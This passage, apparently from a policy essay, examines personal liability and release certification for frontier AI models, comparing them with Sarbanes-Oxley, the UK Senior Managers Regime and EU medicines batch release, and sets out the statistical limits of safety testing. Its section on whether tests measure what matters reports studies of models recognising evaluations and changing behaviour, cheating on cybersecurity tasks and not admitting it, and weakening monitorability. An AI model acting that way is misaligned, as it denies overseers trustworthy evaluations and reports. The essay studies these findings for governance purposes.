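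Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. Suppose the loss would be $2 billion, and that $1 million of safety work would lower the chance of an accident by one in a thousand. The work would save society $2 million on average. It would save the company only $100,000, because the company can lose no more than its assets, so a company that looked only at its own finances would not do it. It might also build a plant that should not be built.

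The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking care then removes the company's liability as well as making an accident less likely, so even a company that could not pay the full damages may find care worthwhile. Lawmakers could partly solve the problem with a negligence rule, without making any individual answerable.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think that AI, like nuclear power, may cause harms that "could exceed any industry's ability to compensate". In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get money quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, it does nothing to limit the size of an accident.

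Making an individual liable for money would not fix this, because even a very rich executive can pay less than the company. Personal liability adds something only if it includes a penalty that the company cannot suffer, such as prison or a ban from the profession. Shavell mentions criminal liability last, after other remedies including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, direct safety regulation and extending liability to others who control the injurer, such as a parent company. He also warns that punishment is costly to society. On this economic reasoning, fines on the developer are not enough when it could cause more harm than it can pay for, but making the person who signs the certification liable is only one of several ways to supplement them.

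### Does bad news travel upward?

Tsetis writes that personal exposure makes leaders worry about risks that are not on the checklist, and ensures that problems reach them early instead of being played down as they are reported upward. His evidence is his own experience of running one company. Exposure could also have the opposite effect. If the law punishes only those who knew of a problem, an executive may prefer not to hear about it. Two large regimes in finance have tried to deal with this.

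Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company must each certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that:

- they have reviewed the report, and to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission;
- to their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
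- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated how well they work;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls.

The duty to design the controls is important here because without it, an executive who signs "to my knowledge" could avoid liability by knowing very little. Certification also helps auditors. *Financial Assurance*, from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes financial audits as reviews of claims that management has already certified about its controls and its figures.

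Section 906 adds a separate certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the officer acted wilfully. According to the reference site PolicyRisk, if misconduct forces the company to restate its accounts, section 304 requires the two executives to repay bonuses and profits on the company's shares from the 12 months after the original filing. Courts have applied this even to executives who took no part in the misconduct.

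In the summer of 2002, shortly before the act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the leaders of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. The order gave researchers an unusually clean test of certification. If investors learned something new from a sworn statement, share prices should have moved when it arrived. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, compared companies that certified with those that did not and found no significant effect on share prices. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose by a statistically significant amount. Banks' accounts are particularly hard for outsiders to read, which may be why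 investors valued a personal assurance more from banks.

Share prices reflect whether investors valued the signature, but not whether it changed how executives behaved. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) examined how companies managed their reported earnings before and after the act. Manipulation through accounting estimates increased steadily from 1987 until 2002, then fell significantly. After 2002, however, companies did more manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Executives appear to have moved from a method that an auditor could challenge to one that was harder to detect. A developer whose certifier answered for test results might likewise stop manipulating the results and start choosing easier tests.

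The improvement in accounts is also hard to attribute to the signature. Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told a congressional subcommittee that the act's benefits included better reporting and an early warning system. But the act also created an independent regulator to inspect audit firms, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and strengthened audit committees. These changes came within a few years of personal certification, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects.

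Prosecutors have seldom used section 906's criminal penalties for false certification. The first chief executive tried on the charge, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005. The penalties may still deter false certification, since a perfectly effective threat would produce no prosecutions. But the argument for section 906 then depends on executives fearing a penalty that has rarely been imposed.

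### The British test of reasonable steps

The United Kingdom created the Senior Managers Regime in response to the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which closely matches the many-hands problem. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve a senior manager before the manager starts the job, and the firm must file a statement of what that manager is responsible for.

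If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that part of the business, but only if it can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. These are the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove their innocence, but dropped the idea before the rule took effect. A manager who did not know about a problem can still be at fault if a reasonable manager would have asked about it. Penalties can include fines, public censure and a ban from the industry.

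A separate criminal offence is a closer parallel to releasing a dangerous model. A senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if they knew it might and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Unlike the American offence, which depends on a false statement, this one punishes an extremely bad judgement about risk.

In a December 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, about 95% of the firms that answered its survey said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This evidence is self-reported, and the firms were replying to a regulator that supervises them and helps run the regime. A year earlier, the other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had found that many banks could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules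 would look like in their own business. That finding also came from talking to firms, but it is more persuasive because they had no reason to make themselves look bad.

Regulators have completed few enforcement cases against senior managers. The best known ended in fines for Barclays' chief executive in 2018 and a former chief information officer of TSB, another bank, in 2023. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, the low number is equally consistent with the rule deterring misconduct and with managers having learned to satisfy it only on paper.

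The government and both regulators have been trimming the regime since July 2025 while keeping personal accountability. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) changes the rules on criminal record checks, references, and the documents that set out who is responsible for what, mostly from 24 April. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the industry showed "widespread appetite to streamline the regime, but without undermining its benefits". This too is the opinion of regulated firms, but it counts for a little more than the survey because they did not have to defend the parts they wanted to keep.

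A bigger change needs legislation. The Treasury proposed repealing the sections of the law behind the Certification Regime, according to *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. That regime makes firms confirm every year that certain less senior employees are fit for their jobs, which has little in common with certifying a release. The government also wants regulators to decide on senior managers within two months instead of three. The FCA already decides within two months in 94.7% of cases, by its own figures (2026). Approving senior managers in advance would suit AI better than having a regulator approve every release, because the approval attaches to the person and need not delay a launch.

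Neither regime provides much evidence about the standing to refuse, because a chief executive who signs the accounts has no boss in the company to stand up to, and a British senior manager usually runs the business that he or she answers for. An employee of an AI company who faced prison would have a strong reason to object to a release, but would have no more power to prevent it than before unless the refusal had legal force, as a Qualified Person's does.

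### Paying the signer to carry the risk

*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) shows why a heavy fine on the certifier still has an effect when the certifier demands and gets a higher salary to offset the risk, even though the company then seems to bear the penalty.

In one example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Taking care lowers the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to the employee, less than the $2,000 in effort. The employee is therefore careless, even though the company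 must pay for all the harm.

If the state imposes a fine of $100,000, which the company could not collect itself, the employee has about $133,000 to lose. Being careful reduces the chance of losing it by three percentage points, which is worth $4,000 and justifies the effort. Pay has to rise by about $1,000 to make up for the risk of the fine. The employee still has a reason to be careful, because the extra money comes in any year without an accident, whether or not the employee took care. The company also gains, because its cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state deducts the employee's fine from what the company owes.

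If the company promised to refund the fine, however, the employee would again have only the wages to lose and would again be better off being careless. Polinsky and Shavell would still allow such promises when the employee's liability and the company's add up to the full harm, because the company would then bear the cost of any extra accidents and would weigh it against the benefit of protecting its staff.

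That condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. A developer that could never pay for the worst harm its model might do would not bear the full cost of a careless certifier, so it would have less reason to make the certifier pay penalties personally. It might prefer to refund every penalty so that the certifier worries less and signs quickly. The stronger the case that company fines are too small, the less one can rely on the company to leave the penalty with the certifier.

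In the model, naming someone in advance also has a practical advantage. Employees who work in a team may expect to escape blame because nobody can tell who was at fault. If the chance of identifying the culprit is only one in two, the penalty must be twice as large as it would be if identification were certain to have the same effect. A signature raises that chance, at least for the signer, so a smaller penalty is enough.

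Polinsky and Shavell favour a negligence standard for the individual and strict liability for the company. An employee who can avoid the penalty entirely by meeting a clear standard has a strong reason to meet it, while the company still pays for the harm. They warn that courts make mistakes, and that employees who fear a mistaken verdict may be too careful. The British test of reasonable steps is close to their standard for individuals.

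Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered the related question of when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor mainly benefited from it. Typical examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. His conditions include that ordinary penalties on the wrongdoer are not enough, and that the gatekeeper can reliably stop the misconduct even if the wrongdoer would rather hire someone more obliging. An outside certifier would fail the latter condition if developers could shop around for a signature. A chief executive with a large shareholding would not be a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, because they would both make the decision and be one of its main beneficiaries.

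### How far this carries over to AI developers

The many-hands premise fits Google DeepMind, which leaves approval to a committee, better than it fits Anthropic, where an investigator would know to start with the two designated approvers. Thompson's argument supports adding personal legal liability at either company, but only for faults that the approver could have avoided.

The premise that fines are inadequate is convincing for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the harm. It is much less convincing for missed reports or untested safeguards, where a legislature could raise the maximum fine. Tsetis's complaint about small fines is therefore a better argument for larger fines than for personal liability.

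The claim about bad news is plausible, but little evidence supports it. The best observed data, on American company accounts, cannot separate the effect of the signature from other influences, and the most favourable British data are self-reported by firms. The claim about refusing a release depends on a law that blocks release without the signature, as medicines law does. Paying the signer a higher salary is harmless, but a developer that is free to reimburse the penalty could cancel most of its effect.

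Dismissal is a weak threat to people whom other companies are eager to hire. Polinsky and Shavell made this point about employees in general, and it applies fairly strongly to senior AI staff. A ban on certifying releases would still apply at the person's next employer, and no company could cancel it by reimbursing the person.

The British financial regime is easier to adapt than the American one. American executives certify accounts that follow established accounting rules, and no comparable rules exist for the risks of a new model. British regulators judge what a manager did about the risks, so a regulator could apply the same test to a model release even if experts still disagreed about whether the model had been safe.

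## Checking a specification and judging an open-ended risk

A regulator can decide afterwards whether a manager took reasonable steps, but a release certifier would have to sign a statement before the model is released. The most serious objection to certification is that no statement about a frontier model could mean as much as the Qualified Person's statement about a batch of tablets.

The Qualified Person signs a conformity certificate, which states only that the batch meets a written standard. Approving a frontier model is a risk acceptance. The person approving it decides that the remaining risk is tolerable, without a complete standard to check against.

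A conformity certificate is true or false on the day someone signs it, and another expert with the same samples and records can usually find out which. Nobody can check a decision to accept a risk in this way. Suppose an executive releases a model that has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster. The outcome alone would not show whether the decision was reasonable or reckless on the evidence available at the time.

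Medicines law gives these two decisions to different people. A regulator that approves a blood-pressure drug accepts that some patients will feel dizzy and a few will fall. The Qualified Person who certifies each batch does not reassess that risk. Someone certifying the release of an AI model would have to decide whether its risks are acceptable as well as sign the certificate, because no regulator has accepted them beforehand.

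### Who writes the standard

A tablet's manufacturer proposes the specification in its application, but the regulator can demand changes before the first sale. Afterwards, the company cannot loosen the limits without going back to the regulator. The European Medicines Agency assesses many of these applications. Its *Quality by design* guidance requires one specification for a medicine at release and another for the end of its shelf life. The company may choose how to ensure that batches meet the release specification, but must describe its method in the application.

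Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, AI developers would keep writing most of their own standards. The government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each large developer would identify its own thresholds for considering a model potentially catastrophic. OpenAI proposed a similar division of labour in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the blueprint's annual audit would test only whether a company had followed its own framework. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore pass every year.

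Stricter thresholds would be hard to write. According to Khan, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model or how far AI is speeding up its own development, or even to test whether a model can help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements itself.

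Researchers can write partial specifications. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language models, gives the example of a claim that a system will respond safely to at least 99% of prompts drawn from a defined set of harm-eliciting prompts. That claim is precise enough to test, but someone has to choose the prompts and decide whether 99% is good enough. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable if the failures are insults, but would not be if they are instructions for making nerve gas.

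Specifications for medicines can also miss dangerous defects. In 2008, batches of the blood thinner heparin passed the standard laboratory tests even though they contained a cheap contaminant that behaved like heparin in those tests. Patients had severe reactions and some died. Regulators then added tests that could detect the contaminant, and every later batch had to pass them. Adding tests can fix a medicine's specification because each new batch is supposed to be the same product. A new frontier model has abilities that its predecessor lacked, so tests corrected after a problem with one model may not detect the problems of the next.

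### Two certificates side by side

Suppose a tablet's label states that it contains 5 mg of the active ingredient, and the marketing authorisation allows a batch to average between 4.75 and 5.25 mg. The laboratory tests a sample and finds 4.94 mg. If everything else is in order, the Qualified Person certifies the batch, and anyone who doubts the figure can test the samples the factory keeps. Some statistical uncertainty remains because the laboratory has measured only a few tablets out of perhaps a million. But the other tablets came from the same blend and the same press, and the amount of drug in a tablet does not depend on who takes it.

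Suppose a developer's staff make 10,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and none succeeds. If the model's true failure rate, meaning the probability that an attempt succeeds, is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If p were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure.

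The certifier could honestly sign a statement that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed 3 in 10,000 in attempts like those the staff made. If the public then makes 100 million similar attempts, that bound allows for up to 30,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would have a 37% chance of passing every test, and would then fail about 10,000 times in public use.

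| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 100 million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 570,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 140,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | about 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | about 1 |

To bring the bound down to a single failure, the staff would have to run three times as many tests as the public will make attempts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a target of one failure in a billion and gets roughly three billion runs without a failure. For ordinary software, it suggests proving mathematically that most inputs cannot cause a failure and testing only the rest. This requires an exact definition of failure, and nobody has written one for dangerous advice.

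Public test sets are usually much smaller than the 10,000 tests in the example. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would get through a test set without giving one. It would pass StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, 73.1% of the time, and AdvBench, which has 520, 59.4% of the time. Bringing the chance of passing below 5% takes just under 3,000 requests, and the largest set in the review has 2,100. Developers also run private tests, which may be much larger.

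A more cautious formula does not solve the certifier's problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical certification of AI systems under regulation, uses Hoeffding's inequality. After 10,000 tests without a failure, this gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.2%, some 40 times higher than the rule of three. If the law required a rate below 0.1%, the model would not qualify, however safe it was. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. It also warns that the true rate may always be higher than the certified one, and that the law must allow for this. At 95% confidence, a properly calculated bound can still be too low up to one time in twenty, so a wrong number on a certificate would not by itself prove that the signer was at fault.

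### Why real use is less favourable than the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that the public's attempts resemble the testers'. But people who want a model to do harm search for wording that gets past the safeguards, rather than picking requests at random, and once they find it they can repeat it and share it. A trick that no tester thought of might work every time. The heparin case suggests that people also adulterate medicines deliberately, and EU rules require safety features on many packs to keep out fakes. But patients who buy genuine tablets do not usually try to alter them.

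Some failures will be of kinds nobody has seen before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies the "missing mass", the combined probability of all failures that have not yet appeared in testing. Without assumptions about how failures are distributed, no number of tests fixed in advance can guarantee that this probability is low, because there could always be many undiscovered failures that are individually rare but common in total. The paper's method recalculates an upper bound as results come in and stops testing once the bound falls below a chosen level, while limiting the risk of stopping too soon. This is better than picking a round number of tests, such as 10,000. But the guarantee applies only to conditions like those of the tests, so it would offer little assurance about a model that customers later connect to a tool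 the testers never tried.

Tests are often less independent than their number suggests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, but to only 90 prompts. Repeating prompts is a good way to find out how often a model gives a bad answer to a question it usually handles well, but it provides much less information about other questions. The paper also multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict failures in use, and shows that the prediction depends on whether "failure" covers only harmful answers or also includes cases where the model produced gibberish or should have refused.

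Safeguards can fail together as well. Suppose a model's own refusals miss one dangerous request in 10,000, and so does a separate filter. Together they will miss only one in 100 million if their misses are unrelated, but still one in 10,000 if the same trick defeats both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that, when failures may be related in any way at all, testing the parts separately gives no better guarantee than testing the system as a whole.

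AI agents add a further complication because they carry out long tasks in many steps. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 per step, an agent has a 26% chance of at least one failure in a task of 1,000 independent steps. But in a count of failures, deleting a temporary file weighs the same as shutting down a hospital's computers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* makes the general point that a clean test record puts a limit on risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures do.

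Some of this is too pessimistic. A developer can watch how people use the model, ban accounts and block a trick after its first successes, so 30,000 failures would not simply accumulate. Researchers can also extrapolate from tests better than the rule of three does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad result, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Starting from 10,000 tests, such forecasts would reach 10 million queries, a tenth of the number in the example.

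### Whether the tests measure what matters

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and this can affect what they do, whereas measuring the drug in a tablet does not change how the tablet behaves.

Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures are from Anthropic's published safety assessment, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A certifier would need that estimate to know how far to discount the results.

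Certifying a new model is difficult partly because a finding about one version may not hold for the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the environment as part of a test of behaviour. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post describes the results as very tentative, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one artificial environment.

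Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose changed performance in opposite directions. A certifier could add a safety margin if tests always made models look too safe, but an error whose direction varies with the model and the test is harder to correct for.

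A score can also mislead because the model cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that five frontier models all cheated on a set of cybersecurity tasks AISI gave them. Most would not admit it when the testers asked. A model that cheats gets credit for a skill it may not have, so a threshold based on its score measures the wrong thing. The cheating is also worrying, but it is a different risk from the one the test was meant to measure.

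Testers are also short of time. Some told Axios that they now get far less time with models before release, while the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A factory can quarantine a batch until the laboratory has finished, but an outside tester usually can't delay a model's launch to finish testing.

### After the signature

The Qualified Person certifies a product that is supposed to stay the same until its expiry date, and studies of how it ages support that expectation. An AI model may change the week after it is certified, because the developer updates it, gives it a web browser, or lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of developers, warns that an audit conclusion that was accurate when reached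 may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

To deal with this, the FRONTIER Act would require a new public report for a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning, and publishing the weights. The government would write the detailed criteria, and the developer would have to describe in its framework how it applies them. This covers only the developer's own changes. Once the weights are published, other people can remove the safeguards on their own computers, and the developer and the certifier may never find out.

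Mistakes with tablets may be discovered through complaints from pharmacies, reports of side effects or a retest of stored samples, but discovering mistakes with models depends on monitoring, which is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report of 2 December, that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. The institute uses its own tests of models before release to track the properties that allow an overseer to catch a misbehaving agent. It found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than it had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions that one recent failure happened during the institute's own testing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand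 poorly. A certifier who approves a model on the assumption that monitors will catch whatever the tests missed is therefore relying on a second uncertain judgement.

Some models have one advantage over medicines, which is that they are easier to recall. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone within minutes, whereas a medicines company has to track down boxes in pharmacies and homes. One purpose of the EU's batch release rules, according to the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), is to make the relevant records and Qualified Persons easy to identify if a recall is needed. But a developer cannot recall published weights, and withdrawing a model does not take back instructions that someone has already obtained from it. The case for strict requirements before release is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a model behind an interface.

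### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act's test of "acceptable" mitigation is the most explicit attempt so far to put the judgement into law. An IVO must consider whether a developer has reduced the catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it, given the probability and size of both.

The most natural way to apply this is to multiply each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model should bring $40 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the expected loss rises to $100 billion and the model fails. With no record of past disasters to estimate from, two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten about such a probability and sign opposite opinions in good faith.

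The definition also sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. A model that promised a cure for cancer could acceptably carry a much larger chance of catastrophe than one that wrote better advertisements. Economists might defend that, although the people who would suffer the catastrophe may not be the people who enjoy the benefits. The bill gives no method for comparing deaths with dollars, and it does not specify whether benefits should be measured against having no such model or against the models already on sale. The choice of baseline could change whether a model's risk counts as acceptable.

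"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Because the risk must be foreseeable, an assessor could properly give a favourable opinion on a model with a danger that nobody had imagined. That seems fair to the assessor, but the definition therefore leaves out the unknown failures that are hardest to test for.

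The bill does contain the beginnings of something more like a specification. To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and how it will keep them up to date. The government may grant the licence only if it finds every element adequate, and must revoke it if technology makes the methods obsolete. After a few years, officials might have a body of approved tests with known limits, but a partner who signs in the first year would not have them.

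### The Qualified Person's room for judgement

*The European Qualified Person* (Stassen, 2025) describes a job that combines legal accountability with scientific judgement in increasingly complex factories, so it is a little unfair to call the Qualified Person a checker of lists. If Qualified Persons already make judgements and answer for them, certifying medicines and certifying AI models may be more alike than they seem.

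Qualified Persons' main opportunity to use judgment comes when something unexpected happens in manufacturing or testing. Under section 3 of Annex 16, they may then certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and an assessment concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016), published by the UK regulator's MHRA Inspectorate when the UK still applied EU rules, gives the example of a medicine labelled for storage below 25°C that reaches 29°C for three days on its way to Europe. Earlier studies found no problem after three months at 30°C. The Qualified Person may certify the batch, provided the company had designed the shipment to stay within the limit. If nobody had controlled the temperature, the warm journey would not count as unexpected, and the Qualified Person could not rely on the studies to certify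 the batch.

The company cannot use this route routinely, and its staff must find and correct the root cause. Batches already made when the problem was discovered may qualify, but to keep working in the new way, the company must apply to change the authorisation. According to *Unexpected deviation*, a trade summary of EMA guidance, a Qualified Person may sometimes accept a departure from a limit that applies partway through manufacture, if a risk assessment confirms that it affects neither the process nor the product. In exceptional circumstances, certification may also continue while the company fixes a repeated problem, so that patients do not run short of medicine.

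Some safety tests allow no discretion. Biological medicines, which manufacturers often make in living cells, can pick up viruses or tiny bacteria called mycoplasma. Under EMA's *Questions and answers for biological medicinal products*, a batch should be rejected if its unprocessed material fails a test for either, and section 3 does not apply.

All of these judgements are about whether a small departure matters in a product whose normal properties are known. The Qualified Person may conclude that the effect is negligible, but not that it is serious and still worth accepting. The FRONTIER Act's definition allows that second conclusion.

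EU rules allow for cases where using a substandard product may be worth the risk, and they leave that decision to the treating doctor rather than the Qualified Person. Some cancer treatments consist of a patient's own modified cells, and if a batch misses its specification, the patient may not live long enough to receive another. EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of out-of-specification batches* (2026) says that the Qualified Person cannot certify such a batch. The manufacturer may still supply it to avoid an immediate significant hazard to the patient, if it sends the doctor an evaluation of the risks and the doctor asks for the batch after considering the patient's condition. The manufacturer should inform the authorities within 48 hours of supplying it, and the patient must be told about the product.

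Like a release certifier, the doctor accepts a risk without a complete standard for judging it. But the doctor does so for one identifiable patient, who faces a known danger without treatment. The certifier would be accepting risks for millions of people who have never heard of the decision.

### The approval of a new drug

Approving a new drug is a closer medical parallel to releasing a frontier model, because the product is new, the evidence is incomplete, and someone has to decide whether the benefits justify the risks. For many new medicines in the EU, a scientific committee at the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence and the European Commission grants the authorisation, but no official personally guarantees that the drug is safe.

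The rule of three also limits what drug trials can show. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and a million later patients could include 1,000 cases. Regulators accept this risk because the alternative is to keep useful drugs from patients for decades. They ask the company to keep collecting data and can suspend the drug if serious harms emerge. An agency has a stronger claim to make such a decision on the public's behalf than an employee of the developer, however conscientious, because it publishes its reasons and has no share in the profits.

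Khan contrasts two proposals that AI developers made in June 2026. OpenAI's blueprint would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each frontier model before release. But the centre could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on American aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's proposal is much closer to drug approval than OpenAI's.

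Putting a government agency in charge would not in itself improve the tests. Khan notes that the government lacks the methods, specialists and access to models it would need, although it could acquire them. She thinks a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five leading American developers to assess. Drug trials are easier to interpret than model tests, since a drug has a defined dose and use and cannot recognise that it is in a trial.

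If lawmakers created an agency with that power, a named person at the developer could have a job much more like the Qualified Person's, such as certifying that the released model is the one the agency approved. If lawmakers copied only the signature requirement from medicines law, without the prior approval, one employee would have to do the regulator's work too.

### When there is no checklist

Supporters of personal liability can use this objection to argue that frontier AI needs a personally accountable signer more than medicine does. If a complete standard exists, an inspector can check the product against it and fine the company when it falls short, so it hardly matters how worried any individual is. Without one, the public depends on someone inside the company to look for problems that no rule covers. Tsetis makes this point when he writes that exposed leaders worry about risks that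 are not on the list.

Extra effort does improve safety somewhat, even when the tests are imperfect. For example, raising the number of tests passed without a failure from 10,000 to a million lowers the upper bound on the failure rate a hundredfold. A certifier who faced personal liability might insist on an extra month of testing, bring in a team of adversarial outsiders, or ask why the monitoring staff seem unhappy. Other professionals are also liable for their judgement. Surgeons have no complete checklist for deciding whether to operate, yet courts still find some of them negligent. Khan does not discuss personal certificates, but she thinks liability for severe harm is what would give a developer's other duties some force. She adds that OpenAI's blueprint leaves this liability as a bare principle.

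The reply works less well if the penalty depends on what happens afterwards. Imagine 100 careful certifiers, each approving a model with a 1% chance of disaster, and 100 careless ones, each approving a model with a 3% chance. On average, four of these models would cause disasters, one of them approved by a careful certifier. Punishing whoever signed would penalise one careful certifier and three careless ones, and leave the other 97 careless certifiers unpunished. Fear of punishment also cannot help a certifier find a failure that no available test would detect.

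The law would do better to judge how the certifier reached the decision, as the British test of reasonable steps does. It could then act against careless certifiers without waiting for a disaster. A court judging a surgeon can ask what competent colleagues would have done, and it can draw on thousands of surgeons and decades of practice. Frontier models have only a handful of developers, who compete with one another and change their methods within months. A court could already recognise gross carelessness, such as ignoring a failed test or hiding a warning. It would find it much harder to judge an honest decision to release a model after 10,000 clean tests when a more cautious developer would have run a million.

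## What a certificate could honestly say

Tests of a frontier model are always incomplete, so nobody could honestly certify that the model is safe. An officer could honestly certify something narrower, such as that the published test results are accurate. But a statement narrow enough to be true may leave out the failures that matter most.

### Four things an officer could sign

In a disclosure certificate, the officer states that the developer's published account of the model, including the known weaknesses of the tests, is true and complete except for details withheld for security. The obvious standard of fault is knowing falsehood, as in SB 1047's perjury clauses. A court would have to decide whether the account was wrong or left out something important, and whether the officer knew, but not how dangerous the model was.

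Lawmakers could demand more than honesty from certifiers. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, executives who sign the registration statement for new shares can be liable to investors for a serious error in it. They escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, but the company itself has no such defence.

In a framework certificate, the officer states that the developer followed its own safety framework. Negligence is a fair standard here because the officer can check whether staff ran the required tests, installed the safeguards and got the right approvals. A court would compare the records with the framework, then ask whether a reasonable officer would have noticed any departure.

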